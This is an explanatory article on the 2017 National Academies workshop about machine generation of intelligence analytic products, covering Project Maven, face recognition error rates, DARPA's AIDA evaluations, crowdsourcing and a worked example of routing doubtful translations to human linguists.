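# The 2017 National Academies workshop on machine generation of analytic products from multi-source data

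## Who held the workshop, what they asked, and what kind of document came out

On 9 and 10 August 2017, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a workshop in Washington on how far machine learning could take over writing and checking intelligence analysis. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, paid for the event, and more than 300 people registered to follow it in the room or online. Linda Casola, the rapporteur, wrote the National Academies' record of the workshop, *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017).

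The Academies are private institutions that advise the nation on science. Their Intelligence Community Studies Board arranges studies and meetings on technical questions that matter to the intelligence agencies. Casola lists 15 board members in 2017, mostly from universities, with a few from other organizations such as McLean Hospital and the State Bar of California. The board set up a six-person planning committee for this workshop, led by Rama Chellappa, a computer vision researcher at the University of Maryland.

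### Why ODNI wanted machines to write

An analytic product is anything an intelligence agency gives its customers to explain what the data mean, such as a long assessment, a morning update or an alert that something has changed. Innocentive's *The ODNI-OUSD(I) Xpress Challenge*, the notice for a prize contest that ODNI ran in 2017, defines the term broadly enough to include any report a person writes after digesting information, in business or government. According to the notice, spreadsheet macros could already turn numbers into routine reports, but reports from text were much harder to automate. Multi-source products are even harder to automate because they draw on different kinds of data, such as satellite images, video, speech and social media posts about the same port.

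Intelligence agencies were collecting data faster than their analysts could read it. The National Academies' *Learning from Noisy, Adversarial Inputs*, the chapter on a session from the workshop's second morning, reports that David Honey, ODNI's director of science and technology, said the agencies' data problem grows as they collect more. Trajectory Magazine's *USGIF Hosts Machine Learning & Artificial Intelligence Workshop* quotes Jason Matheny, then director of the agencies' research funding arm, IARPA, telling an industry event in Virginia that the agencies were "well past the point" where human analysts could supply enough "brains and eyeballs" for the mission. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then a senior defence intelligence official, described hiring 1,000 more analysts as neither realistic nor feasible, according to the magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

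David Isaacson, the ODNI programme manager who opened the workshop and himself an intelligence analyst, had a somewhat different complaint, about delay. *The ODNI-OUSD(I) Xpress Challenge* (Isaacson, 2018) describes the existing methods of producing and distributing analytic products as a frequent bottleneck between the agencies and the policymakers and soldiers they serve. In an interview before the workshop, published in SIGNAL Magazine as *The Intelligence Community Challenges Industry*, he said he wanted software to do some of the work on subjects that get few analysts. In the same interview, Honey went further and described machines that would learn which questions an official tends to ask and prepare the answers in advance.

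The difference matters because too much video calls for software that finds things in video, while speeding up a slow report takes software that can write. ODNI was already testing software that writes when the workshop met, through a contest called Xpress. Entrants' systems received a question and a fixed set of thousands of articles and blog posts on national security, and had to produce a finished report with no human intervention. Entries closed five weeks before the workshop. *ODNI & OUSDI announce winners of “Xpress” analytic product generation challenge*, published by Intelligence Community News the following February, reported that 387 teams had registered and 13 had submitted something that answered the brief. The best system, by Simon Cazals, produced its responses in about ten seconds on ordinary hardware.

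Isaacson conceded that trained analysts still wrote better reports, but suggested that a decision-maker in a hurry might find the machine's version "good enough". That is in tension with Honey's statement to SIGNAL Magazine before the contest that machine-made products would have to meet the same standards of analytical integrity as human ones.

### The definition and the questions

For the workshop, ODNI defined machine generation of analytic products as the use of algorithms to "discover, interpret, and relay actionable information or insights to a consumer" quickly and accurately. Flagging a vehicle in a drone video counts as discovery, and sending the flag straight to a commander may count as relaying. Most of an analyst's skill lies in interpretation, which means working out what the vehicle is doing there and why it matters. The definition does not require a written report, so talks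 about object detection and text generation could both fall within it.

The statement of task, printed as an appendix, set two research challenges: machine-based methods for generating analytic products and machine-based methods for automating their evaluation. Evaluation got much less time, with an hour-long panel and a short talk on measurement later that afternoon. A follow-up workshop returned to evaluation a year later, and the National Academies' *Workshop Statement of Task* presents that workshop as a response to quality concerns from 2017.

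Speakers also received seven questions. They were asked to identify the primary issues, describe the research knowledge base, give the current and "next level" performance metrics, and predict the "level after next" of research and development performance. The remaining questions concerned the enabling technologies, the training of a scientific workforce, and the objectives and metrics for success.

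The statement of task also included cultural, regulatory, policy and legal issues, but the programme barely covers them. The National Academies' agenda has one session on privacy and ethics, with one talk. Most of the other sessions are organised by type of data, with images and video first, then language, then social media. Honey urged ODNI to look at how technology, people and processes work together instead of improving components one at a time, and a programme divided mostly by data type was not well suited to that.

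### Deep learning, labels and small data

Much of the progress that speakers described came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using adjustable weights and passes the result on. To train a network to recognise trucks, engineers show it an image that a person has labelled "truck" or "not truck", measure how far the output is from the label, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with many examples. In 2017 the method usually needed large data sets labelled by people.

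Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, told the workshop that labelling data is expensive and that nobody could rationally expect enough people to label everything the intelligence community holds. He also described the problem of "long tails", the many specific or rare objects for which few examples exist. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, said deep learning succeeds on signals only if there is enough training data and the data are stationary, meaning that their statistical character does not drift over time. An opponent who changes equipment and habits will tend to violate both conditions.

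Speakers at the workshop used "small data" to mean having too few examples to train a model in the usual way, whether or not those examples were structured. The official definition, which the National Academies took from an IBM infographic, doesn't fit that use, because it covers data that are low in volume, structured and delivered in batches. Chellappa listed methods that generalise from small data among his goals for more than five years ahead, and added that humans already do this well.

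### IBM and Project Maven

In two of the opening talks, Josyula Rao, an IBM Fellow, gave the industry perspective, and Travis Axtell, from the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, gave the operational perspective, on Project Maven. The next morning, Rao asked Rodriguez from the floor which approaches to use when the images are very few and very specialised. He also asked how deep learning would handle general problems in security, since adversaries were using AI tools to synthesise malware that gets past security controls. Rodriguez answered that there was work on both offence and defence, but little economic incentive to do it, so gaps would remain without additional investment.

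Maven was the Pentagon's programme for applying machine learning to military imagery, and in August 2017 it was less than four months old. It grew out of an idea from Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps colonel at the Pentagon, who wanted to use AI to go through drone footage. According to Lawfare, a colleague of his paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The resulting demonstration, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared, impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense. Work's memo of 26 April, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (2017), argued that the department had to "do much more and move much faster" with AI. Shanahan took charge of the team, which began with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

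Cukor told the Department of Defense's news service that Maven's immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, chiefly ones that mattered in the fight against Islamic State. The department had millions of hours of video to get through, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or possibly three times as much work as before. Under ODNI's definition, this is discovery, because Maven's software found objects while analysts still decided what the objects meant and wrote the product.

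In January 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the government, took over the imagery side of Maven. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes how the agency's computer vision automatically detects, identifies and characterises objects in imagery and video as part of various military analytic workflows.

### What weight the proceedings can bear

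Casola's document is a proceedings, a record of what people said at a meeting. The National Academies, the planning committee and the other participants do not endorse the opinions in it. In a consensus study, by contrast, an expert committee weighs the evidence and agrees on the text, which usually includes findings and recommendations, and the result is the institution's position. If a speaker in the proceedings urges the government to fund a line of research, that is one person's advice, and sometimes that person is well placed to do the research.

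Anthony Hoogs, who directed computer vision at the software company Kitware, had several roles in the workshop. In his talk, which Kitware (2017) summarises, he recommended that the agencies invest in problems that industry was neglecting and support open-source frameworks and data sharing. His example was an IARPA programme on surveillance video for which Kitware held the testing and evaluation contract. Hoogs also led the panel on evaluation, reviewed the draft proceedings, and sat on the planning committee, which chose the workshop's programme and participants. The Academies disclose all of these roles, and his advice may well have been sound, but the talk, the panel and the review are not three separate endorsements of it.

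Several people had more than one role in the workshop. Five of the six committee members gave talks. The sixth, John Kelly, worked at IBM, as did Rao. Two of the five reviewers of the draft, Hoogs and Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University, had helped plan the workshop and spoken at it. Edward Felten of Princeton oversaw the review, and none of the reviewers saw the final draft.

The statement of task also gave the sponsor, ODNI, a security review before publication. The meeting was unclassified and the Academies put video of the sessions online, so there was probably little to remove, and readers can check the summary against the recordings. All this makes the proceedings good evidence of what a group of prominent researchers thought worth telling an intelligence sponsor in August 2017. They are weaker as a survey of the field, because the organisers chose the speakers, who were largely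 the organisers themselves.

### The capability technology tables

The closest thing to a collective forecast is an appendix of three tables. Participants had time at the end of each day, about three hours in all, to compile what the agenda calls a capability matrix. The first table lists current capabilities, the second those that speakers expected within three to five years, and the third those more than five years away. Entries stand under the name of the speaker, or in one case of the evaluation panel. The coverage in the National Academies' tables is patchy:

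| Speaker and subject | Current | 3–5 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich (machine learning), Joseph Mundy (satellite imagery), Chellappa (images and faces), Peter Pirolli (how analysts make sense of data), Mark Riedl (social conventions) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dragomir Radev (language), Chris Callison-Burch (crowdsourcing), evaluation panel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hoogs (activity in video) | No | Yes | Yes |
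| Rodriguez (image search at global scale) | No | Yes | No |
| McKeown (text), Amanda Stent (conversation) | No | No | Yes |
| Rao (industry), Axtell (Maven), Boyan Onyshkevych (multi-source data), Rob Fergus (social media), Devanand Shenoy (energy), Ellen Voorhees (measurement), James Donlon (research funding) | No | No | No |

The entries also differ in kind. Chellappa gives a checkable figure for a face verification system, which accepts 91 per cent of true matches while wrongly accepting one false match in 10,000. Stent's long-term list is mostly things the government should sponsor or encourage, and Rodriguez's short-term entry repeats his closing plea for more work. Hoogs predicted in both the short-term and long-term tables that keeping up with video would require large farms of graphics processors. Nobody gave probabilities. The three-to-five-year forecasts fell due between 2020 and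 2022, so readers can judge the ones with definite enough wording right or wrong. The long-term table has no end date, so a capability that has not yet arrived does not refute it.

Seven of the 18 people who gave talks have no entry of their own in the matrix, although one of them, Fergus, also sat on the evaluation panel. The seven include all four speakers in the final session, which was named after the matrix. The social media session had already lost half its program. An earlier version of the National Academies' agenda lists a talk by Benjamin Van Durme of Johns Hopkins University on what one can learn from social media posts, and the final version marks it as withdrawn.

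The most damaging omission from the tables is Onyshkevych's talk. He worked at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and gave the only talk in the session on learning from multi-source data, the subject in the workshop's title. The tables otherwise mention combined data only in passing, in entries such as Chellappa's "other multi-modal data". There may have been little research on the subject. Donlon, of the National Science Foundation, had searched the foundation's awards before he spoke, and according to the National Academies he found only a small number of projects focused on multi-modal, multi-source data. The problem seemed to interest practitioners more than the researchers his agency supported.

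## From images, speech and text to one combined product

Software can't combine a satellite image and a radio broadcast until it has extracted something comparable from each, such as a place, a person or an event. Most of the workshop's technical talks were about this first step.

### Images and video

Joseph Mundy of the imagery company Vision Systems began with the trade-off between coverage and resolution in satellite imagery. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning from Image, Video, and Map Data*, he said that Dove satellites, about the size of a shoebox, can photograph nearly every point on Earth, but at a resolution of only about 3 metres. The larger WorldView-4 resolves about 30 centimetres but covers roughly 4 million square kilometres a day, less than 3 per cent of the world's land, so someone has to decide where to point it.

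Mundy's main example was Mosul, in Iraq. Software can estimate the height of a point on the ground by finding it in several images taken from different angles, and a grid of these heights is called a digital elevation model. Researchers built one model from images taken before the city fell in 2014 and another from images taken afterwards, then compared the two to detect structural changes. A building that has lost its upper floors appears as a drop in height, even where shadows or the season make the photographs look different. More generally, Mundy recommended using machine learning to propose what is in a scene and geometric reasoning to prove it.

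Anthony Hoogs of Kitware said that deep learning had so far affected video less than still images. He explained that most research had used short clips containing a single action, which the software only had to name. With surveillance footage, the software must also find when and where something happens, and most of the time nothing of interest does. He also said that little work had been done on combining video with sound.

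### Matching one face against a million

Rama Chellappa reported on Janus, an IARPA programme on face recognition. Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, the software scores how similar the two lists are, and any pair that scores above a threshold counts as a match. Chellappa reported that, at one threshold, the software accepted 91 per cent of genuine pairs and one in 10,000 pairs showing different people.

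The second figure is the false accept rate, or FAR. The proceedings' main text mistakenly expands the abbreviation as "Federal Acquisition Regulation", the government's purchasing rules. The capability table in the National Academies appendix doesn't expand it, but does say that the system can handle a gallery of a million faces.

That addition sounds better than it is. Suppose an analyst compares a photograph of a stranger with a million faces, none of them the stranger's, and keeps Chellappa's threshold:

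1,000,000 comparisons × 1/10,000 = 100 expected false matches.

If the gallery contains the person once, there is a 91 per cent chance that the right face is among the matches, along with about 100 wrong ones. A match picked at random from that list would be correct less than 1 per cent of the time. Cutting the expected false matches to one would require a false accept rate of one in a million. A threshold that strict would also reject more genuine pairs, but Chellappa gave no figure for that setting.

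A search system can rank the candidates and show only the closest few, so nobody has to look at all 100. Its usefulness then depends on how often the right face ranks near the top, which the 91 per cent figure doesn't measure. The false accept rate comes from one test collection, and a gallery full of people who resemble the target would produce more errors.

### Text, speech and social media

Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University gave accuracy figures for several tasks in reading text. They appear in the National Academies' *Machine Learning from Natural Languages*:

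| Task | Accuracy in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and organisations in English | 89% |
| Finding events | 63% |
| Finding relations between the things named | 59% |
| Telling positive from negative opinion in English | 80–85% |
| The same, transferred to another language | 40–50% |
| Identifying opinion about a particular target | 59% |
| Identifying fake news | 65% |

Software was good at identifying names, but an analytic product is mostly about events and relations. Each added source brings more evidence but also more mistakes. For example, if a program extracts one event from each of two reports, is right 63 per cent of the time and makes its errors independently, it gets both events right only about 40 per cent of the time.

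McKeown also discussed summaries, the closest thing in her talk to a finished product. Most systems copied representative sentences from the original text, and she warned that the results were not always coherent or accurate. Newer systems edited and combined the extracted text, with some success. In a project on tweets by gang members in Chicago, her team needed social workers to explain the language before the team could label posts as "aggression" or "loss".

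Dragomir Radev of Yale described how programs represent words as vectors, lists of numbers derived from the words that tend to appear nearby. Adding the vectors for the words in a phrase gives a usable meaning for many phrases but fails for idioms. Mundy asked him why attempts to give language software knowledge of the world had struggled. Radev replied that hand-built ontologies, formal catalogues of the kinds of things that exist and how they relate, were fading, and that the future lay in resources that machines learn automatically. In his own talk, Mundy had by contrast predicted that mature ontologies would supply "vast sources of linked knowledge" for satellite imagery.

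Amanda Stent of Bloomberg said that speech and dialogue were not solved problems. No general dialogue engine existed. The most common conversational systems filled slots, as when a program collects a date and a destination to book a flight. Researchers lacked suitable data because the conversations collected by the few companies with plenty of data were either uninteresting or full of personal information. Chellappa asked whether a system would ever translate a speaker in real time for everyone else in a country with as many languages as India. Stent cited a survey in which speech researchers judged this unlikely before 2050.

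Rob Fergus, of New York University and Facebook, came closest to presenting a general method for mixed data. According to the National Academies, Facebook's World2Vec system represented users, pages and other items as vectors in a single space, so the distance between any two measured how closely they were related. The position of a post about "football" could show whether it meant soccer or the American game. Fergus had also trained networks on Flickr photographs to predict the words people had posted with them. The networks learned useful representations even though nobody had labelled the pictures for the purpose and the words often described them poorly.

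### Joining the sources

Boyan Onyshkevych described three DARPA programmes that took a more explicit approach. The National Academies' *Learning from Multi-Source Data* outlines their common design. Software for each medium first converts its input into structured statements, such as who attacked whom, where and when. Other software links these statements to each other and to information already stored. Later steps use the resulting model of the world and don't depend on whether a fact came from a photograph or a newspaper.

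The oldest programme, Deep Exploration and Filtering of Text (DEFT), did this for text in several languages and was nearly finished in August 2017. Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents (LORELEI) was designed for disasters in places whose languages have little translation software. DARPA gave the research teams a language and tested them after a day, a week and a month. Their systems had to translate, identify people and places, and fill in "situation frames" with what people needed, where, how urgently, and whether help had arrived. The teams had almost no labelled data, so they prepared resources for 24 languages chosen to represent many language families, and got a few hours of help from a native speaker and a linguist.

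Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA) had not started at the time of the workshop. It was to add images and video, and to keep several explanations of the same events. The reason, according to DARPA's *Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives*, is that analysts often study each medium separately and settle on one interpretation, discarding others for lack of evidence even when nothing contradicts them. Combining those conclusions late in the process can then produce "a single apparent consensus view" that isn't a real consensus. If a bridge collapsed and one newspaper blamed shelling while another blamed neglect, an AIDA system would build both accounts, attach the evidence for each, and let the analyst prepare for either.

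To rank such accounts, software needs a measure of how reliable each piece of evidence is. Chellappa asked how the programme would measure confidence for each medium. Onyshkevych said he would like confidence scores that could be combined across media, but that researchers had only just begun to explore how to do this. Chellappa also asked about non-monotonic reasoning, in which a system withdraws a conclusion when new evidence undermines it. He was told that AIDA systems would process each piece of evidence once before it aged out, which leaves little opportunity to reinterpret an early report in light of a later one.

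The confidence problem persists in newer systems. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) covers 27 open and six proprietary models that take both images and text. The researchers showed each model examples of one kind of visual question and asked what percentage of 100 similar questions it would get right. The average prediction was about 84 per cent, whether or not the model had answered the examples correctly. The predictions identified the harder of two kinds of question in only 52 per cent of pairs, barely better than chance. Estimates like these are too inaccurate for a system that has to weigh a doubtful reading of a photograph against a reliable document.

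Sources also have to line up in time and space. In his second talk, Travis Axtell of the Pentagon's intelligence office said defence researchers were concerned about synchronising sources in time. He added that algorithms had difficulty registering moving objects, which means matching points in one image to the corresponding points in another. A truck travelling at 72 kilometres an hour moves 20 metres in a second, so two cameras whose clocks differ by a second can appear to show two trucks. Hoogs said that cameras often lack a clock exact enough to match individual frames. Axtell thought it more fruitful to calculate the alignment from the images themselves than to place clocks in the scene.

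*TuringSpace* (2026) reports a version of this double-counting error. It analyses 380 failed attempts by three leading models at interactive spatial puzzles and attributes 17 of them to confusion about viewpoint. In the example given, a model counted a person twice because they appeared on two cameras.

### What AIDA's evaluations found

NIST, the US standards institute, ran a pilot evaluation of AIDA systems in 2018 and planned three full rounds between 2019 and 2022. The most detailed public account is *OPERA* (Bisk and Chalupsky, 2023), the final report on a system that Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Southern California built together. Bisk and Chalupsky were assessing their own work, but they are frank about its failures.

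The first full round used material on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine in 2014 and 2015. OPERA ranked well on coverage, meaning how much of the evaluators' prepared accounts its hypotheses included. It did less well on correctness and coherence because it accepted very loose matches to find anything at all. It performed best on a database built by hand.

The second round switched to questions about Venezuela, such as who had killed a named protester at a particular march. All the teams scored low, even with lenient marking, and OPERA did especially badly. For a question about the death of Miguel Castillo, one version of the system found his name but no event connected to it. It then assembled a hypothesis from unrelated deaths and demonstrations elsewhere in Venezuela.

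Bisk and Chalupsky trace much of this to errors that compound. If software wrongly treats two reports as describing the same killing, every later step builds on the mistake, and linking more documents spreads it. AIDA's rules made such mistakes harder to correct. To imitate the security restrictions in a real agency, a barrier called the "membrane" kept the original text from the later stages, so they received the structured statements without the sentences they came from.

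After the poor results, DARPA let the teams open the membrane. OPERA's developers then built each hypothesis from a single document instead of relying on links between documents, and compared the hypotheses as ordinary text to remove duplicates. This reduced the answers to the Castillo question from 14, mostly duplicates, to two. In a rerun on questions the teams had not seen, OPERA's scores improved considerably.

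The task changed in the last round, which dealt with claims about COVID-19. Systems had to find claims in documents, such as that lemon juice cures the disease, and identify who made them and whether other claims supported or refuted them. OPERA came first on six of ten variants of the main measure using another team's extraction software, but finished in the middle of the rankings with its own.

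AIDA therefore still dealt with disagreement, but in a more modest form than Onyshkevych had described. Its final systems could set one claim against another, which is useful to an analyst, but no longer had to assemble competing accounts of a whole situation from many sources. *GAIA* (2023), a report by another team that included Freedman, Chang and McKeown, likewise describes the research as synthesising information to identify conflicting claims.

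Images contributed less than planned. *Updates and Analysis of BBN Panorama for SM-KBP* (Bock, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) describes a third system, which handled only text and images that year for lack of resources. The OPERA report concludes that the programme had reduced to text processing because the pictures in news articles are often clip art or chosen for emotional effect, so they add little about what happened. This explanation applies much less to drone video or satellite images, which record the event directly.

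The evaluations also bear on the disagreement between Mundy and Radev. OPERA's developers found that two descriptions of one event could look quite different in AIDA's ontology even when the underlying sentences were plainly similar. One program might classify the event as an attack and another as a death. Moving to Wikidata, a public database of about 100 million entities, created new problems of the same kind. The developers eventually used ready-made language models to judge whether two claims meant the same thing, roughly as Radev had predicted.

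### Missing examples and the dispute over synthetic data

Speakers named several gaps in data. Mikel Rodriguez wanted more work on rare targets, and Hoogs wanted training methods for small, noisy data sets with inconsistent labels. He also thought industry was neglecting infrared and hyperspectral sensors, among other areas. A hyperspectral sensor records many narrow bands of light, which can help distinguish materials that look alike to the eye.

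James Donlon's survey suggests why nobody had filled the gap in multi-source research. The National Science Foundation provided 82 per cent of federal support for academic basic research in computer science, so its choices largely set the field's direction. Donlon grouped awards by the words in their titles and abstracts and found machine learning throughout them, although he cautioned that researchers often used the phrase as a label. The successes were in problems with plenty of data of a single type. McKeown said that big-data research was very hard to fund unless it connected directly to an established area, and Donlon accepted that the foundation had more to do.

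Synthetic data offered a way around the shortage of examples. An engineer with a three-dimensional model of a tank can render it from any angle, in any light, and every image comes with a correct label. The National Academies reports that the speakers disagreed when Pelayo Fernandez of the Defense Department asked whether data from gamers could help. Rodriguez warned against relying too much on synthetic data because the real world is hard to simulate. Ellen Voorhees of NIST was more negative, saying that in her experience it did not adequately capture the real world or the problem at hand.

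Hoogs thought synthetic data could be powerful when combined with adversarial networks. In these, one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the first to produce more realistic images. He pointed out that the gaming community had openly available models of Russian military equipment. Chellappa argued that some sensitive data would never be available to researchers, so synthetic data was worth using as long as people understood its limits.

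The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Rodriguez had himself suggested mixing synthetic and real examples for rare objects, and Mundy recommended the same for satellite imagery. Engineers can measure whether the mixture helps by training with and without the synthetic images and testing both versions on real ones. Voorhees's objection applies much more strongly to synthetic test data, since an unrealistic test would hide the failure she was worried about.

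Models still had difficulty identifying rare things in early 2026. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* describes WorldVQA, which tests whether models can name specific things in pictures. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.4 per cent, and all the models were overconfident. Newer models have since replaced them, but the result is consistent with Rodriguez's concern about objects with few examples.

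### The forecasts for vision and language

McKeown said that "robust and flexible language generation" was more than five years away, as was interpreting informal text and combined media. General-purpose models now write fluently and accept images and text together, so the main capabilities she listed now exist. Chellappa expected progress on "vision and language" within three to five years but didn't say what would count as progress. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* shows that by 2025 AI systems had passed the human baseline on several standard benchmarks.

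Models now score higher than people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests the ability to judge where objects are relative to each other after something has moved. On questions such as which object is closer, people were right 87.2 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94.2 per cent. On questions that depended on a distance threshold, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the model 85.6 per cent. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the gaps are approximate.

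Other results from the same month are much worse. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities, including counting, which imagery analysts routinely do with vehicles and aircraft. The best model got 27.5 per cent of the counting items right. All the models failed on the same 61.8 per cent of these items, so a vote among them would not have corrected those answers.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, which is the more relevant measure for an agency that runs the same check on thousands of images a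 day. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less on visual perception than on text.

Hoogs made the most specific forecasts about video. He expected human-level accuracy at naming the action in a short clip, and major improvements on surveillance footage, within three to five years. He put human-level accuracy on complex activity in surveillance video on his long-term list. The 2026 benchmarks don't show whether models have reached that level, because none of them tests a model on hours of footage in which almost nothing happens.

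## What the analyst does and what the machine does

Even if software extracted every fact correctly, someone would still have to decide what the facts mean. Peter Pirolli of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition called this work sensemaking. According to the National Academies' *Humans and Machines Working Together with Big Data*, he defined sensemaking tasks as those that involve massive amounts of data and have goals and constraints that are ill-defined at the start. Examples include a patient trying to understand an illness before choosing a treatment and an analyst writing a report that someone will act on.

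Project Maven's software worked from a fixed list of objects, but an analyst judging whether a navy is preparing for war has to work out which ships, speeches or fuel deliveries matter. The answer can change during the analysis.

### Four levels of sensemaking

Pirolli said that when people work with information, processes occur on several time scales, each with its own laws. At the lowest level, the neurobiological, groups of neurons fire together. At the psychological level, a person retrieves something from memory to make a decision. The rational level covers how people organise tasks and solutions, and the social level covers how people communicate and how organisations work.

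The levels matter for design because a tool can help at one level while the main obstacle is at another. A faster search engine, for example, will do little for an analyst who gives too much weight to the last report she read, which is a psychological problem, or for an office where reviewers hold every draft for three days, which is a social one.

Pirolli argued that more technology alone would not close the gap between people's limited cognitive capacity and the growing amount of data. He wanted tools that help people make sense of information faster, and he thought designers needed predictive models of the analyst to build them. Such models would show where analysts tend to go wrong, guide their training, and predict how a new tool would affect their work. They could also help an AI system establish common ground with its user.

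Information foraging theory, which uses mathematical models of how people search for information, already provided some of the groundwork. Pirolli said the theory shows that people make optimising choices, but people can do so and still be biased. An analyst who leaves an archive once it stops yielding anything new is using her time well, but she will miss an important document at the bottom of the last box.

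IARPA's ICArUS programme (Integrated Cognitive-Neuroscience Architectures for Understanding Sensemaking) tried to predict such biases in geospatial intelligence. Researchers analysed the task and its data at several levels, then mapped them onto a cognitive architecture, a computer model of how memory, perception, judgement and problem solving work together. They then simulated neural activity, and Pirolli said the simulations reproduced the data with some fidelity. Reproducing behaviour on a set task is easier than predicting what an analyst will do when the question is changing.

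Pirolli's ultimate goal was a joint activity in which the user and the system each understand what the other is doing. ICArUS is relevant to the system's understanding of the user. For the user's understanding of the system, he pointed to DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme, which was developing learning methods and interfaces that would let a user see why a system did something, correct its failures and predict its behaviour. For instance, if software labels a lorry as a missile launcher and the interface shows that the label depended mostly on the surrounding snow, the analyst has good reason to reject the label. A plausible but wrong explanation could instead make her trust a mistake.

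According to the National Academies, Pirolli expected explainable AI for visual analytics and simulated drone operations within three to five years. He also expected models of sensemaking at the psychological, rational and social levels in the same period, but only for tasks that are well defined and stationary. He said intelligence tasks are neither, because the data and the adversary's tactics change. He put models of people and machines adapting to each other on his long-term list, so his short-term forecast left out most of what makes the analyst's job hard.

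### Cleaning up and discovering

Joseph Mundy suggested a simpler arrangement: machines do the mundane clean-up and people do the discovery. Pirolli replied that there was some debate about this model. He thought the best way to organise people and machines was itself something to study.

Clean-up involves judgement, although it is dull and plentiful enough to make Mundy's division attractive. A program that removes duplicate reports has to decide which reports describe the same event. If it wrongly merges reports of two killings, an analyst can't discover the second one. The OPERA system's developers found that mistakes of this kind spoiled every later step.

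Mundy's division of labor also conflicts with the sponsor's definition, which assigned discovery to algorithms, and with the practice at Maven, where software did the finding. Pirolli gave a better answer for an agency that must choose among these arrangements, although he offered no immediate guidance on the choice.

### Crowdsourcing and ImageNet

Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania talked about a different group, the people who do small tasks for low pay on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Their work is sometimes called "artificial artificial intelligence" because they do what algorithms can't yet do.

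His main example was ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind much of the progress in computer vision. Fei-Fei Li's team gathered candidate images from the internet for each category in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and asked people which ones fitted. Li calculated that one person would need nearly 20 years to check 10,000 candidates for each of 40,000 categories. That works out to about 1.6 seconds for each of 400 million images, without sleep. At 2,000 working hours a year, it would take almost 90 years. On Mechanical Turk, 25,000 workers labelled 11 million images in one year, an average of 440 each.

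Callison-Burch said the main benefit of crowdsourcing was speed, more than low cost. He had also used it for translation. Translation software learns from sentences paired with their translations, and very few such pairs exist for some languages of interest to the agencies. Mechanical Turk workers helped him produce pairs for several of these languages and identify written Arabic dialects.

Callison-Burch found that the workers' translations were about as good as a machine's and that both were worse than a professional's, although extra quality control improved the workers' output. Employers on such platforms can't assume that workers have any particular skill. They also can't send out sensitive data, which includes much of what an intelligence agency holds.

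His remedy was a crowdsourcing platform that the agencies could run internally, with standing pools of language workers, and he expected one within five years. Jonathan Fiscus of NIST said that a group at NGA was already building a new platform. Labels were still needed after those five years. In Defense One (2024), NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described human labelling as the essence of machine learning for computer vision.

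### Sending doubtful items to people

Kathleen McKeown asked about systems in which a component might sometimes be a machine and sometimes a person. Callison-Burch answered that people are usually involved at the start, when they label the training data. He wanted the live system to include a component that would judge each output, keep the machine's version if it was good enough, and otherwise send the item to people.

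"Good enough" depends on what an error costs. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is right about an item, *q* the chance that a person would be right, *c* the cost of the person's time and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Sending the item to a person pays when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*, which simplifies to *p* < *q* − *c*/*L*.

In an invented example, an agency has 1,000 intercepted messages to translate. Its linguists are right 95 per cent of the time, and a wrong translation costs 20 times as much as a linguist's time on one message. The software therefore sends a message to a linguist when the estimated chance that its own translation is right is below 90 per cent (0.95 − 1/20).

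| Messages | Chance the machine is right | Expected errors, machine alone | Who translates | Expected errors after routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 98% | 12 | Machine | 12 |
| 250 | 92% | 20 | Machine | 20 |
| 150 | 70% | 45 | Linguists | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | | 77 | | 39.5 |

When linguists translate 15 per cent of the messages, the errors fall by almost half. Most of the remaining errors are in messages that no linguist sees.

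The rule fails if the software's estimate of its own accuracy is wrong. Suppose the machine is right about only 70 per cent of the 250 messages in the middle row. They still go through, with 75 errors instead of 20, and the total rises to 94.5. This is a realistic worry because current vision-language models predict their own scores badly.

The threshold also depends on who the people are. If the agency used a crowd no better than the machine at its worst, with *q* at 70 per cent, the threshold would drop to 65 per cent and the software would send out nothing. Callison-Burch's findings on translation suggest that this could happen with an unscreened crowd. Cleared linguists are more accurate, but their time is scarce, which raises *c* and again lowers the threshold.

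### Riedl and the unpaid medicine

Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology gave the workshop's talk on privacy and ethics. He discussed value alignment, the problem of getting autonomous systems to pursue only goals that benefit people. The National Academies reports that he distinguished two forms. The strong form constrains a robot so that it never harms anyone, even unintentionally, which Riedl thought nearly impossible. He found the weak form more reasonable. It requires a system to share people's values and behave accordingly, though such a system could still hurt someone by accident.

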